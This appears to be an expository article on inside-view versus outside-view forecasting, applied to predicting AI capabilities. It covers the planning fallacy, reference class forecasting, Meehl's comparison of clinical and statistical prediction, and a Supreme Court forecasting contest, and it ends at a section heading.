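# Inside view and outside view in forecasting AI capabilities

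## What the inside view and the outside view are

The inside view and the outside view are two methods of forecasting. Forecasters who take the inside view predict from the details and causes of the case at hand, such as the plan, the people carrying it out, and the obstacles they can foresee. Those who take the outside view find similar past cases and predict from how those turned out. Psychologists drew the distinction in the 1970s, while studying why planners so often underestimate costs and delays. People who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) now argue over it too, since some reason from what they know about the systems and others from the record of earlier technologies.

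The best-known example comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. In the 1970s he assembled a group to write a high-school course on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the 'inside view'* that after about a year of Friday meetings, he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the group's curriculum expert, how other teams had fared from the same stage. Fox, whose own estimate had been as optimistic as anyone's, realised as he spoke that about 40% of them had never finished. Of the rest, he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He also rated the present group slightly below average. The group discussed this for a few minutes and carried on. The book took eight years, and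 nobody used it.

Fox's other teams were a reference class, the set of past cases with which a forecaster compares the present one. The 40% was a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in that class. Kahneman calls the accuracy of the resulting forecast "surely a fluke", which seems right, since it rested on one man's memory. He claims only that the outside view, with a well-chosen class, shows roughly where the answer lies, and the estimate of two years was far from it.

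### Where the two terms come from

Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of information in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US defence research agency that they published in 1979. Singular information concerns the particular case, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information concerns the spread of outcomes in similar cases, such as how novels generally sell. In their terms, an "internal approach" works from the parts of the specific problem, and an "external approach" treats the problem as one of many.

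Dan Lovallo, who studies business decisions, says in McKinsey's *How to take the 'outside view'* that the present names came later, from his work with Kahneman in about 1993. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Lovallo argued that decision makers treat their problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They blamed excessive optimism on an inside view that "anchors predictions on plans and scenarios", and held that the outside view, applied with equal skill, is much more likely to produce a realistic estimate. The economist Robin Hanson applied that claim to technology in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), a post to a futurists' mailing list. He asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an innovation might come about without checking how long similar ones took.

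Hanson assumes in his question that the inside view tends to produce forecasts that are too early. The definition doesn't require this, since someone who works through all the reasons a machine cannot do a task is also reasoning from the details of the case.

Nor does a forecaster have to choose one method outright. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way of combining them, which starts from the average of the reference class and moves towards the expert's own estimate only as far as the expert's predictive record warrants:

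forecast = class average + *r* × (expert's estimate − class average)

Here *r* is the correlation between such predictions and outcomes, 0 for useless predictions and 1 for perfect ones. Suppose a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its kind average 4,000. If she can pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, a rough value for *r* is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. Her forecast should then be 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. If *r* were 0, she should ignore her impression and forecast 4,000 for every book of this kind.

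Much of the disagreement between the two views is about the terms in this formula: how well people can predict this sort of thing from its details, and which class supplies the average. An expert could fairly object that the procedure almost never predicts an exceptional outcome. Kahneman and Tversky granted this, but replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptions only by wrongly flagging many ordinary cases. They also admitted that there is little or no distributional information for some questions, such as when leukaemia will be cured. They presented the procedure as a suggestion that nobody had yet tested systematically.

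### The planning fallacy

The planning fallacy is a person's belief that their own project will go to plan, even though they know that most similar projects ran late. Kahneman and Tversky traced it to the inside view, arguing that a planner who considers possible mishaps one at a time and dismisses each as improbable will underestimate the chance that at least one of them happens. A building, for example, opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If a project has ten independent ways to slip, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one happens is about 65%.

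In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) measured the effect by asking 37 students near the end of an honours thesis when they would hand it in. The 33 who finished while the researchers were still keeping records had predicted an average of 33.9 days and took an average of 55.5. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as poorly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by that date.

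In another experiment, Buehler and colleagues tested whether the outside view would help. They gave 123 students one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour, and the computer logged when each student finished. A control group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had usually finished such assignments. A third group recalled the same thing, worked out when they would finish this tutorial if they followed their usual pattern, and described how they might finish on that date.

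The control group predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. Recall alone made almost no difference, as the second group predicted 5.3 days and took 6.3. Only the third group avoided optimism on average, predicting 7.0 days and taking 7.0, but its individual predictions were no more accurate. They missed by an average of 1.9 days in either direction, compared with 1.8 in the control group. Using the past removed the bias, since predictions that were too late now balanced those that were too early, but it didn't help predict which students would finish quickly.

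The students remembered finishing past assignments about a day before their deadlines, but they finished this one much earlier. Predictions based on that record would have been too pessimistic.

### Reference classes for large projects

In large construction projects the past cases are on file, and forecasters need not rely on memory. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, sets out reference class forecasting in three steps:

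1. Choose a class of past projects, broad enough for statistics and narrow enough for a real comparison.
2. Work out how the outcome of interest, such as cost overrun, was distributed in that class.
3. Place the new project in that distribution.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher, used data from 172 completed road projects, four-fifths of which had overrun by 32% or less. With these figures, a planner can budget for a new road without guessing what will go wrong. For a motorway estimated at £100 million, the planner should ask for £132 million to be 80% sure of staying within budget, or £115 million for even odds.

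The Edinburgh tram is a useful case for comparing the inside and outside views because its actual cost overrun is known. The tram's planners listed the risks they could foresee, estimated the likelihood and cost of each, and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws many random combinations of mishaps and adds up their costs. In 2007 they concluded that a 15% allowance for overruns had a 90% chance of being enough. Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018), in *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, compared this with official guidance based on 46 rail projects, which put the allowance at 40% for a 50% chance of being enough and 57% for an 80% chance. The actual overrun was 52%.

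This is one project, and Flyvbjerg was judging the planners against official figures he had helped to produce. Still, these caveats don't easily explain the gap between 15% and 52%. The planners had looked at other projects. Their business case cited a handful of light-rail schemes, none with an overrun above 25%. Two years earlier they had classed the tram as "standard civil engineering", a category whose data came from three road projects. So a forecaster can consult past projects and still choose ones that support an optimistic forecast. Choosing is even harder for AI, because people disagree about which cases are similar. Flyvbjerg acknowledges this difficulty for unfamiliar technologies in general, and adds that precedent may fail to predict outcomes more extreme than any on record.

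### Method, position and formula

Because "inside" and "outside" are spatial words, people easily confuse how a forecaster reasons with whether the forecaster is involved in the project. *Planning Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, advises planners to ask "an experienced outsider" how long similar projects have taken. That may be good advice, but it changes both the method and the person forecasting. If the answer proves accurate, the reason could be the record of similar projects or the outsider's lack of a stake in this one.

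Method is the choice between reasoning from causes and reasoning from similar cases. Position is a separate matter: an insider works within the organisation or process in question, and an outsider does not. Fox was an insider, and he supplied the outside view. The four combinations all occur in AI forecasting. Take the question whether an AI system will score 90% on some benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring such systems) by the end of next year:

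| | Inside view | Outside view |
|---|---|---|
| **Insider** | A laboratory researcher predicts from unreleased test results and the changes her team plans for the next model | The same researcher checks how often her laboratory has hit its earlier targets on time |
| **Outsider** | A professor studies the published design of the models and argues that they lack an ability the tasks require | A generalist forecaster looks up how long earlier benchmarks took to go from a similar score to 90% |

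Buehler and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of standing outside a task. They recruited 123 observers and gave each one facts about a student in the control group of the tutorial experiment, including the student's own predicted date. The observers forecast 8.5 days on average, while the students had predicted 5.5 and taken 6.8. Observers who saw only the student's thoughts and plans, with no past record, still forecast 8.0 days. Standing outside the task therefore made people more cautious, whatever information they had, but not more accurate. The observers missed by 2.7 days on average and the students by 1.8, a difference that could be chance.

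A forecaster's position also affects their motives. Cities that compete for transport funds, for example, gain from low cost estimates. Flyvbjerg distinguishes honest optimism from strategic misrepresentation, his term for deliberately skewing a forecast to win approval. Reference classes can correct honest optimism, but planners who skew forecasts deliberately don't want to use them, so he also wants independent reviewers and penalties for misleading forecasts.

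Forecasters also differ in whether they combine evidence by judgment or by a fixed rule, a contrast psychologists tested by comparing clinicians with statistical formulas. This distinction is separate from the one between inside and outside views. The tram's simulation was a formula, but *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) classes such simulations as inside views because their inputs are planners' guesses about their own project. Fox took an outside view without a formula by recalling a reference class.

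Some writers also use "inside view" for a person's own reasoning before they take other people's opinions into account, according to *Inside vs. outside view*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement. In 2021 the writer Daniel Kokotajlo proposed replacing "outside view" with more exact terms.

### Scoring forecasts

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often such events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen.

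Suppose three people forecast ten events, and five of them happen. Anna gives every event a 50% chance. Each of her errors is 0.5, so her Brier score, the mean squared error, is 0.25, and her calibration is perfect. Ben gives 80% to the five events that happen and 20% to the five that don't. His calibration is worse than Anna's, since everything he put at 80% happened, but his score is better, at 0.04, because he gave higher probabilities to the events that happened. Carla gives every event 90% and scores 0.41, which is worse than Anna's score.

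A forecaster who uses only the base rate will have a record like Anna's. One who also knows the details might have a record like Ben's, but one who trusts the details too much will have a record like Carla's. Kahneman and Tversky had evidence that Carla's problem is common. When people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained some unknown quantity, the true value typically fell outside the range more than 25% of the time, rather than the expected 2%. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were an exception. They see the same patterns repeatedly and soon learn how each forecast turned out.

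Scores from different sets of questions are not comparable, because anyone can get close to zero by forecasting only near-certainties. In a fair contest, both sides answer the same questions, and enough of them that one lucky hit like Fox's does not decide the result. The organisers also have to record what each side knew and when, because a laboratory employee who has seen an unreleased result may win for that reason alone, and a forecast made in June has an advantage over one made in January. They have to define in advance what will count as a yes. The claim that AI will "transform" programming by 2028 is too vague to score, while a forecast of a stated score on a named benchmark by a stated date leaves much less room for dispute.

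## Clinicians compared with statistical formulas

Researchers have compared the predictions of experts and simple rules since the 1920s. Most of the early studies concerned predictions about people, such as who would break parole, do well at college or recover from an illness. Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed about 20 of these studies in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. He asked whether a clinician or a formula predicts better when both use the same information about a person.

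Clinical judgment, in this literature, means combining evidence in one's head, without a fixed rule. Parole officers and bank managers use it, as do doctors. Mechanical prediction, also called actuarial or statistical prediction, uses a fixed rule or formula, so the same facts always give the same answer. The rule can be very crude. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois parolees by counting how many of 21 factors, such as having held a job, were in their favour. One of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists were no better at identifying the men who would reoffend, and they left many cases undecided.

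Meehl set rules for a fair comparison. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, name two as the most important. The clinician and the formula must work from exactly the same data, and researchers must judge the formula on cases they didn't use to build it, because a formula with enough terms can fit any set of past cases by luck. The computer scientist Benjamin Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, also stresses that Meehl's question covers only problems with a short list of possible outcomes. Meehl thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

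A formula of this kind is an example of the outside view because it treats the patient as one of many. Some psychologists thought this was a mistake in principle. Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that this delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so. Allport said he either will or won't, and anyone who knew all the causes in his life could tell which. Ten years later, the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill replied to a similar complaint in medicine that doctors who call every patient unique still choose treatments by what they have seen work before, sometimes in only two or three cases. Meehl agreed more with Hill, but he thought the results should settle the matter.

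### Parole and shock therapy

Between October 1977 and May 1978, interviewers in Pennsylvania questioned 1,035 prisoners who had come up for parole and made a recommendation on each to the parole board. The board reached a final decision on 743 of them, released 84.7% of those, and departed from the interviewer's recommendation only once. The interviewers also rated each prisoner's general prognosis, risk of future crime, risk of dangerous crime and potential for assault. John Carroll and four colleagues then followed the parolees for a year. About a quarter failed by the board's standards, for example by absconding, facing a new criminal charge or breaking the terms of their parole.

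According to Dawes and colleagues' account of the study, the interviewers' ratings were almost worthless as predictions. The highest correlation between any rating and any of these outcomes was 0.06. A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and the number of prison rules broken in the past year reached 0.22, which is also poor, accounting for only about 5% of the variation in outcomes. But the interviewers had the same background facts, had also talked to the prisoner, and still did worse. Their ratings of assault potential did better among parolees convicted of new offences, correlating 0.27 with the seriousness of the crime, but whether the person had ever used heroin correlated 0.45 on its own.

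Among the 630 or so prisoners who were released, the interviewers couldn't tell the better risks from the worse. This result could understate their skill, because if they kept the most dangerous prisoners inside, their best predictions would never show up in the data. Dawes and colleagues reply that critics have to invent a new excuse of this sort for every study, which is true but doesn't answer this objection. The release rate is a better answer. The board released about 85% of these prisoners, so selection removed only a small part of the range.

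The second study came from psychiatry, and the margin was much wider. In 1941 Wittman published a 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some items were nearly factual, such as how long the psychosis had lasted, and others were highly interpretive, such as whether the patient had an "oral-erotic" character. Wittman weighted the items by their importance in earlier studies, without fitting the weights to the patients being assessed. The hospital's psychiatrists made their own forecasts at a conference before treatment began, and the therapy staff judged the results afterwards.

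*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) gives the results for 343 patients. Of the 56 who went into remission, the scale had predicted 90% correctly and the psychiatrists 52%. For the 139 who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. Across all five grades of outcome, this works out to about 81% for the scale and 45% for the psychiatrists. Grove and Meehl suspect that the earlier forecasts partly influenced the staff who judged the outcomes, which would have raised the psychiatrists' scores.

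The scale was built from the kind of impressions that psychiatrists form every day, so they seem to have noticed the right things but combined them badly. The psychologist Hillel Einhorn found the same in 1972 with pathologists who examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer. Their overall ratings of severity had almost no relation to how long the patients lived. A formula that combined the same pathologists' ratings of nine specific features did predict survival, though only modestly.

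### How large the advantage is

Most comparisons were closer than these. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, and substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In Grove and Meehl's earlier summary of the same work, 64 studies (47%) favoured the formula, 64 (47%) were near ties and 8 (6%) favoured the clinician. A study counted as favouring either one only if the difference was about as large as that between 60% and 50% of predictions correct.

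In roughly half of the studies, the formula did not clearly beat the clinician. Grove and Meehl would give the ties to the formula because formulas are cheaper, which matters for a hospital's budget but has no bearing on accuracy. Their other argument is better. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information used in the formula and more, and in no study was the reverse true. A tie under those conditions suggests that the extra information helped the clinicians little, or that they lost as much accuracy elsewhere as they gained from it.

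Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas in which clinicians do better, but the eight exceptions had no subject or profession in common. Experience and years of training also made no real difference to how well clinicians did compared with the formula.

The second large meta-analysis, by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners. Palo Alto University's *What do recent meta-analyses reveal about the comparison of structured professional judgment* reports that the meta-analysis found a 13% advantage for statistical methods overall and a 17% advantage for predictions of violence or crime. Recht reports that, of 48 predictions, 52% favoured the formula, 38% were about equal and 10% favoured the clinician. The two large meta-analyses must share many of their studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

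Much of this evidence is also old. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined nine reviews of how well people predict violence and reoffending. Two-thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and 89% had serious flaws. Many used legal decisions as a stand-in for clinicians' predictions. In 2025 Viljoen and Goossens published a preregistered meta-analysis of 31 studies that directly compared risk assessment tools with unaided judgment. The studies included 45,673 judgments of risk, and the tools still predicted violent, sexual and general offending better.

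*Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* reports that therapists and a statistical model were about equally accurate in a recent trial of an online treatment for self-injury. The model was a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees. Both predicted which of about 130 patients would stop injuring themselves. The therapists were right 63% of the time and the model 67%, a difference well within chance. Predicting that every patient would stop would have been right 49% of the time, so the therapists had some ability to predict outcomes. But they were no more accurate when they felt confident than when they didn't, and there was no sign that they improved as they treated more patients.

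### Why formulas predict better

Recht thinks the result is close to a mathematical necessity once everyone agrees to score predictions by their average. Take a group of parolees whose files are identical in every respect that the forecaster can use, and let *q* be the share of them who reoffend. If a forecaster gives each one a probability *p*, the average Brier score for the group is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

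No forecaster can change the first term on the right. The second is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the best possible prediction for everyone in the group is the group's base rate. Suppose *q* is 25%. A table that gives 25% every time scores 0.1875. An interviewer who gives half of these men 5% and the other half 45%, for reasons unrelated to how they turn out, also averages 25%, but her inconsistency adds 0.04, for a score of 0.2275.

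The argument assumes that the future resembles the past and that the interviewer has no useful facts beyond those in the file. It also shows only that the best forecast is some function of the data. People needed the studies to learn that a formula as rough as Burgess's count would match trained psychiatrists.

Inconsistency is a large part of the trouble with human judges. Researchers can split a judge's predictions into three parts: one that a weighted sum of the evidence reproduces, a consistent remainder, and random variation. Any skill at seeing patterns that the sum misses would be in the consistent remainder. Dawes and colleagues report that, in study after study, only the weighted sum had any relation to the outcomes, so the patterns that judges consistently relied on beyond it didn't help them predict.

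This explains an odd finding by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg. In 1970 he studied clinicians who diagnosed patients from a personality test. He worked out from each clinician's past diagnoses how much weight they gave to the various parts of the test, then used the resulting formula to make diagnoses in the clinician's place. The formula only imitated the clinician and contained no information about which diagnoses had been right. It was still generally more accurate than the clinician, because it applied the clinician's policy every time.

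In an invented example, a professor rates applicants to a graduate programme from a test score, undergraduate grades and letters of recommendation. All three are scaled so that 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. An analysis of several hundred of her past ratings shows that she rates applicants roughly as though she weighted the test 0.3, grades 0.2 and letters 0.5. The last column of the table uses the weights that would have best predicted how earlier students did, which are 0.4 for the test, 0.4 for grades and 0.2 for letters.

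| Applicant | Test | Grades | Letters | Professor's rating | Model of the professor | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Emil | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Farid | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The model of the professor gives Dora 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.63. The professor put Farid first, perhaps because one of his letters was unusually warm or because she read his file after lunch. By the professor's usual standards, Dora should have come first, and the other two formulas also rank her first. Farid might still turn out to be the best student, but over many applicants, such departures from the professor's usual standards are mostly noise.

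The column of equal weights is the work of Robyn Dawes, a psychologist then at the University of Oregon. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) uses "improper" for formulas whose weights are not chosen to fit the outcomes. In Kahneman's summary, quoted in *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook, 2013), the method is to pick a few scores that have some value as predictors, put them on a comparable scale and add them up. Such a formula is likely to predict new cases about as well as one with carefully fitted weights. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) had gone further and argued that even formulas with random weights were superior to real judges.

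Equal weights do almost as well as the best weights because good predictors of the same thing tend to go together, as students with high test scores usually have good grades. If each pair of predictors in the example has a correlation of 0.5, scores from the best weights will correlate 0.99 with the equal-weight scores and 0.95 with scores from the professor's lopsided weights. Choosing relevant predictors, getting the direction of each one right and applying the rule every time matter more than the exact weights. Grove and Meehl did find, however, that fitted weights gave the best results, and that adding up raw scores without first putting them on a common scale did not work as well.

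More complex models seem to add little on data of this kind. *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling* cites a 2019 analysis of 145 sound comparisons in medicine, in which machine-learning models were no better than ordinary regression at distinguishing higher-risk from lower-risk patients.

Clinicians also rarely find out how their predictions turned out. Dawes and colleagues ask how many psychologists trace their patients years later to check a prognosis against a written record. Without that record, clinicians tend to remember having expected whatever happened. People who build a formula get this feedback from the start, because they have to collect the outcomes before they can fit it.

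### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the best-known argument for the clinician's side. In his example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should estimate a chance near zero instead. A broken-leg cue is a rare, decisive fact that a formula leaves out and that justifies overriding it. No formula can list all such facts in advance, so it seems that a sensible person with a formula should do better than the formula alone.

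Meehl accepted that clinicians may notice such things. He wanted someone to count how often they were right when they said a case was different, and to ignore them if they did worse than the table.

Improving on a formula by overriding it is harder than it looks. Suppose a yes-or-no rule is right in 70 cases out of 100, and an expert reverses it in 20 where something seems off. If those 20 are no different from the rest, the rule was right in 14 of them, and the total falls from 70 to 62. To gain anything, the expert has to find cases in which the rule is wrong more than half the time, although it is wrong in only 30% of cases overall. Knowing that someone has a broken leg easily meets that standard, but a bad feeling about them usually doesn't.

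Goldberg gave experts a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis on a personality test, and their judgments were less accurate than the rule. In 1986, Hal Arkes, Dawes and Caryn Christensen ran a similar test in which people judged which of two baseball players had won a most valuable player award. They told people, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than people who knew less, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups would have done better by always following the rule.

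Dawes also tested overrides on his own colleagues. He had found that a cut-off on grades and test scores could eliminate 55% of the applicants whom Oregon's admissions committee considered and rejected, without eliminating anyone it accepted. When the department adopted the cut-off, he told the committee that it would see only applicants who passed. He then secretly included some who had failed but had a particular strength elsewhere in their files. If good reasons to override the cut-off were common, some of these applicants should have stood out. The committee noticed nothing and rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission. For every applicant below the cut-off with a special strength, there was one above it with a comparable strength. The result shows only that the committee would not have wanted these applicants, not how they would have done as students.

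Larger studies outside the laboratory have found similar results. *Discretion in Hiring*, by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018), studied 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation made worse hires on average. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023), studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and their overrides were mostly no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to react less to striking events.

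That minority suggests that overrides can work when the person has information and not only an opinion. In intensive care in 1989, for example, a specialist who had examined the patients predicted their outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. Dawes and colleagues count this as a breach of Meehl's rules, since the specialist had seen things that never entered the score, but the advantage is still real for anyone who wants to know which patients will live. Within about two years, though, the system's designers had a new version, APACHE-III, that predicted survival in intensive care better than such judgments did. Once people know what the expert is noticing, they can often add it to the formula.

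A formula can also include an expert's opinion as a predictor. Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch recommended this for business forecasts in 1990, proposing "50% model and 50% manager". Averaging with fixed weights is itself a mechanical rule, so the manager cannot choose when to ignore the model. Whether this helps depends on what information the expert adds. In the self-injury trial, adding the therapists' predictions to the model did not improve it.

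Risk assessment in criminal justice falls somewhere in between. With some tools, evaluators score a fixed list of items and then give a final rating that can differ from the total. Chevalier (2017) compared the final ratings with the totals across 69 samples with 10,871 people. A standard measure of accuracy is the chance that an assessment ranks a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender, which is 50% for pure guessing. It was 70.1% for the final ratings and 69.8% for the totals, so letting evaluators depart from the total made almost no difference to accuracy. Two equally accurate measures may still capture different information, in which case using both would be better than using one.

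### When expert intuition is reliable

Some experts do have excellent intuition, and Meehl's findings don't imply otherwise. Chess masters see strong moves at a glance. The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options. Klein admired expert intuition, which Kahneman distrusted, and the two spent several years trying to work out where they disagreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that they mostly agreed.

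They settled on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the available cues reliably predict what will happen, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They did not include confidence, because people can feel just as sure of a judgment when neither condition holds, as the therapists in the self-injury trial did.

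Weather forecasters meet both conditions, which fits the good calibration Kahneman and Tversky noted. Parole interviewers meet neither, because what a parolee does depends heavily on things like which old friends he runs into in his first week, and the interviewer may never learn what happened. Kahneman and Klein put long-range political forecasting in the same class because it has too little regularity for anyone to learn from.

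The conditions apply to tasks rather than people, so the same person can meet them on one question and not on another. An AI researcher who guesses whether a change to a model will improve its test scores may learn the answer within days, and may do this hundreds of times. If she predicts the year in which AI systems will do most of her job, she will get one answer, years later. Her record on the first kind of question is therefore weak evidence of her accuracy on the second.

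### Many past cases of the same kind

All the formulas in this literature depend on a supply of similar cases with known outcomes. Burgess had 3,000 parolees. Admissions committees see a new set of applicants every year, and the US Supreme Court, where researchers later tested a formula against legal experts, decides dozens of cases a term. Equal weights reduce the need for data, but someone still has to know which predictors matter and in which direction, and that knowledge comes from earlier cases.

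Recht points out that populations change faster than people update their formulas, and that medical risk scores may stay in use for decades after they have stopped working well. Dawes and colleagues knew of this objection but thought it was mistaken, because statisticians can revise a formula as results come in. Donald Rubin did this for 82 law schools, predicting students' performance from their grades and admission tests. He took each school's own formula and moved it part of the way towards the average for all the schools. The results were generally better than those from either the school's formula from the year before or the average alone. Kahneman and Tversky proposed the same compromise for predicting book sales. Rubin's method works because the schools are alike and new results arrive every year, and this kind of updating handles gradual change well but sudden change poorly.

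Someone forecasting when AI systems will be able to run a company doesn't have several hundred earlier cases to learn from. The outcome is hard to define, nobody has agreed on the predictors, and there may be only one case. Meehl's results therefore can't show that a trend line or a base rate from earlier technologies will beat an AI researcher's judgment on such a question. They don't favor the researcher either, who still lacks the practice and feedback that good intuition requires. Recht notes that if new cases are completely unlike the old ones, the clinician has as much trouble as the actuary.

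## Predicting Supreme Court decisions: experts, models and crowds

Most cases before the US Supreme Court come from a lower court. The party that lost there, called the petitioner, asks the Court to reverse the decision, and the respondent asks it to affirm. Nine justices vote, and the majority decides. A term starts in October and ends the following summer, so forecasters find out within months whether they were right.

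In 2002 the political scientists Andrew Martin and Kevin Quinn and the law professors Theodore Ruger and Pauline Kim ran the Supreme Court Forecasting Project, a contest between a statistical model and legal experts to predict the coming term's decisions. They posted both sets of forecasts on the project's website before oral argument in each case. The justices vote only after oral argument, so even someone working inside the Court could not have known the result.

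### The model and the experts

The nine justices had sat together since 1994 and had decided 628 cases. For each case, Martin, Quinn and colleagues, in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making*, used six facts:

- the circuit it came from (the federal appeals courts are divided into circuits, most of them regional)
- the area of law, such as civil rights
- the type of petitioner, such as an employer or an injured person
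- the type of respondent
- whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative
- whether the petitioner raised a constitutional question

They picked these because each was available before the argument and had a plausible link to the result. Someone with no legal training could record most of them.

They built classification trees from the 628 cases to predict how each justice would vote. A classification tree is a series of questions about a case in which each answer leads either to another question or to a prediction. An algorithm picks the questions that best separate a justice's past votes. For some justices, the trees also used the predicted votes of their colleagues.

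Sandra Day O'Connor, a moderate conservative, often cast the deciding vote. The first question in her tree was whether the lower court's decision was liberal. In *Grutter v. Bollinger*, an appeals court had allowed the University of Michigan's law school to consider race in admissions. The researchers coded this as a liberal decision on civil rights, so the tree predicted, with no further questions, that O'Connor would vote to reverse. A conservative decision would have led to more questions, such as which appeals court it came from, because she tended to affirm conservative decisions from the Second Circuit, which covers New York.

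O'Connor voted to affirm, so the prediction was wrong. The same term included *Gratz v. Bollinger*, about the university's undergraduate admissions. All six facts were the same, so the model again predicted that she would vote to reverse, and this time she did. The law school assessed each applicant individually, while the undergraduate office gave minority applicants a fixed number of extra points. Any lawyer reading the two files would have noticed this difference, but the model's six facts could not capture it.

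The other side consisted of 83 experts, 71 of them academics and 12 appellate attorneys. Thirty-eight had clerked for Supreme Court justices. The organisers aimed to have three experts in the relevant field forecast each case without consulting one another. They gave the experts the lower court's opinion and references to the parties' briefs, and let them use anything else. This breaks Meehl's rule that both sides should have the same data, but in the experts' favour.

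The model's forecasts were outside-view forecasts, with the 628 earlier decisions as the reference class, while the experts mostly took the inside view. In a survey after they had made their forecasts, the experts put great weight on earlier Supreme Court opinions. Large majorities considered the circuit, the petitioner's identity and the respondent's identity unimportant, although these were half of the model's inputs.

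### The results for 2002

The model predicted 51 of 68 outcomes correctly, or 75.0%. The experts made 171 forecasts on the same cases and got 101 right, or 59.1%. If both were equally accurate in the long run, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in forty.

That calculation treats the 171 forecasts as independent, although most cases had two or three experts who could all be misled by the same thing. Martin and colleagues also compared the model with the majority view of the experts on each case. The majority was right in 40 cases and wrong in 21, and the other 7 were ties between two experts. If a third expert had settled those ties with the group's usual accuracy, the consensus would have been right 64.7% of the time. The model would still have been ahead, but a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in four.

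On individual votes there was almost no difference. The model got 400 of 600 right (66.7%) and the experts 1,015 of 1,494 (67.9%).

### Always predicting reversal

Neither side's score means much without a baseline, and the simplest baseline is to predict that the Court will always reverse. The Court chooses most of its cases, and justices have less reason to take a case if they think the lower court got it right. According to *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016), the Court reversed in 63% of cases over 35 recent terms, and always guessing "reverse" is common wisdom among lawyers.

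This rule's score in any term is the share of cases that the Court reverses. At the long-run rate of 63%, it would have got about 43 of the 68 cases right, 8 fewer than the model. That is still better than the experts' individual accuracy of 59.1% and close to their consensus. But the rate varies. In the 2024 term it was 73%, and at that rate the rule would have got 50 right, one fewer than the model.

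The experts' forecasts of outcomes were probably no better than a rule that requires no knowledge of the case. The model may not have been much better than that rule either, because its lead depends heavily on how often the Court happened to reverse that year.

This baseline also depends on the reference class. Katz and colleagues counted 28,009 outcomes from 1816 to 2015, and the Court affirmed in about 60% of them. A forecaster who used the whole record would have predicted "affirm" every time and done badly for the past 50 years. Katz and colleagues found that using about ten terms of history worked best, but they could tell only in hindsight.

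### Why the experts did better on votes than on outcomes

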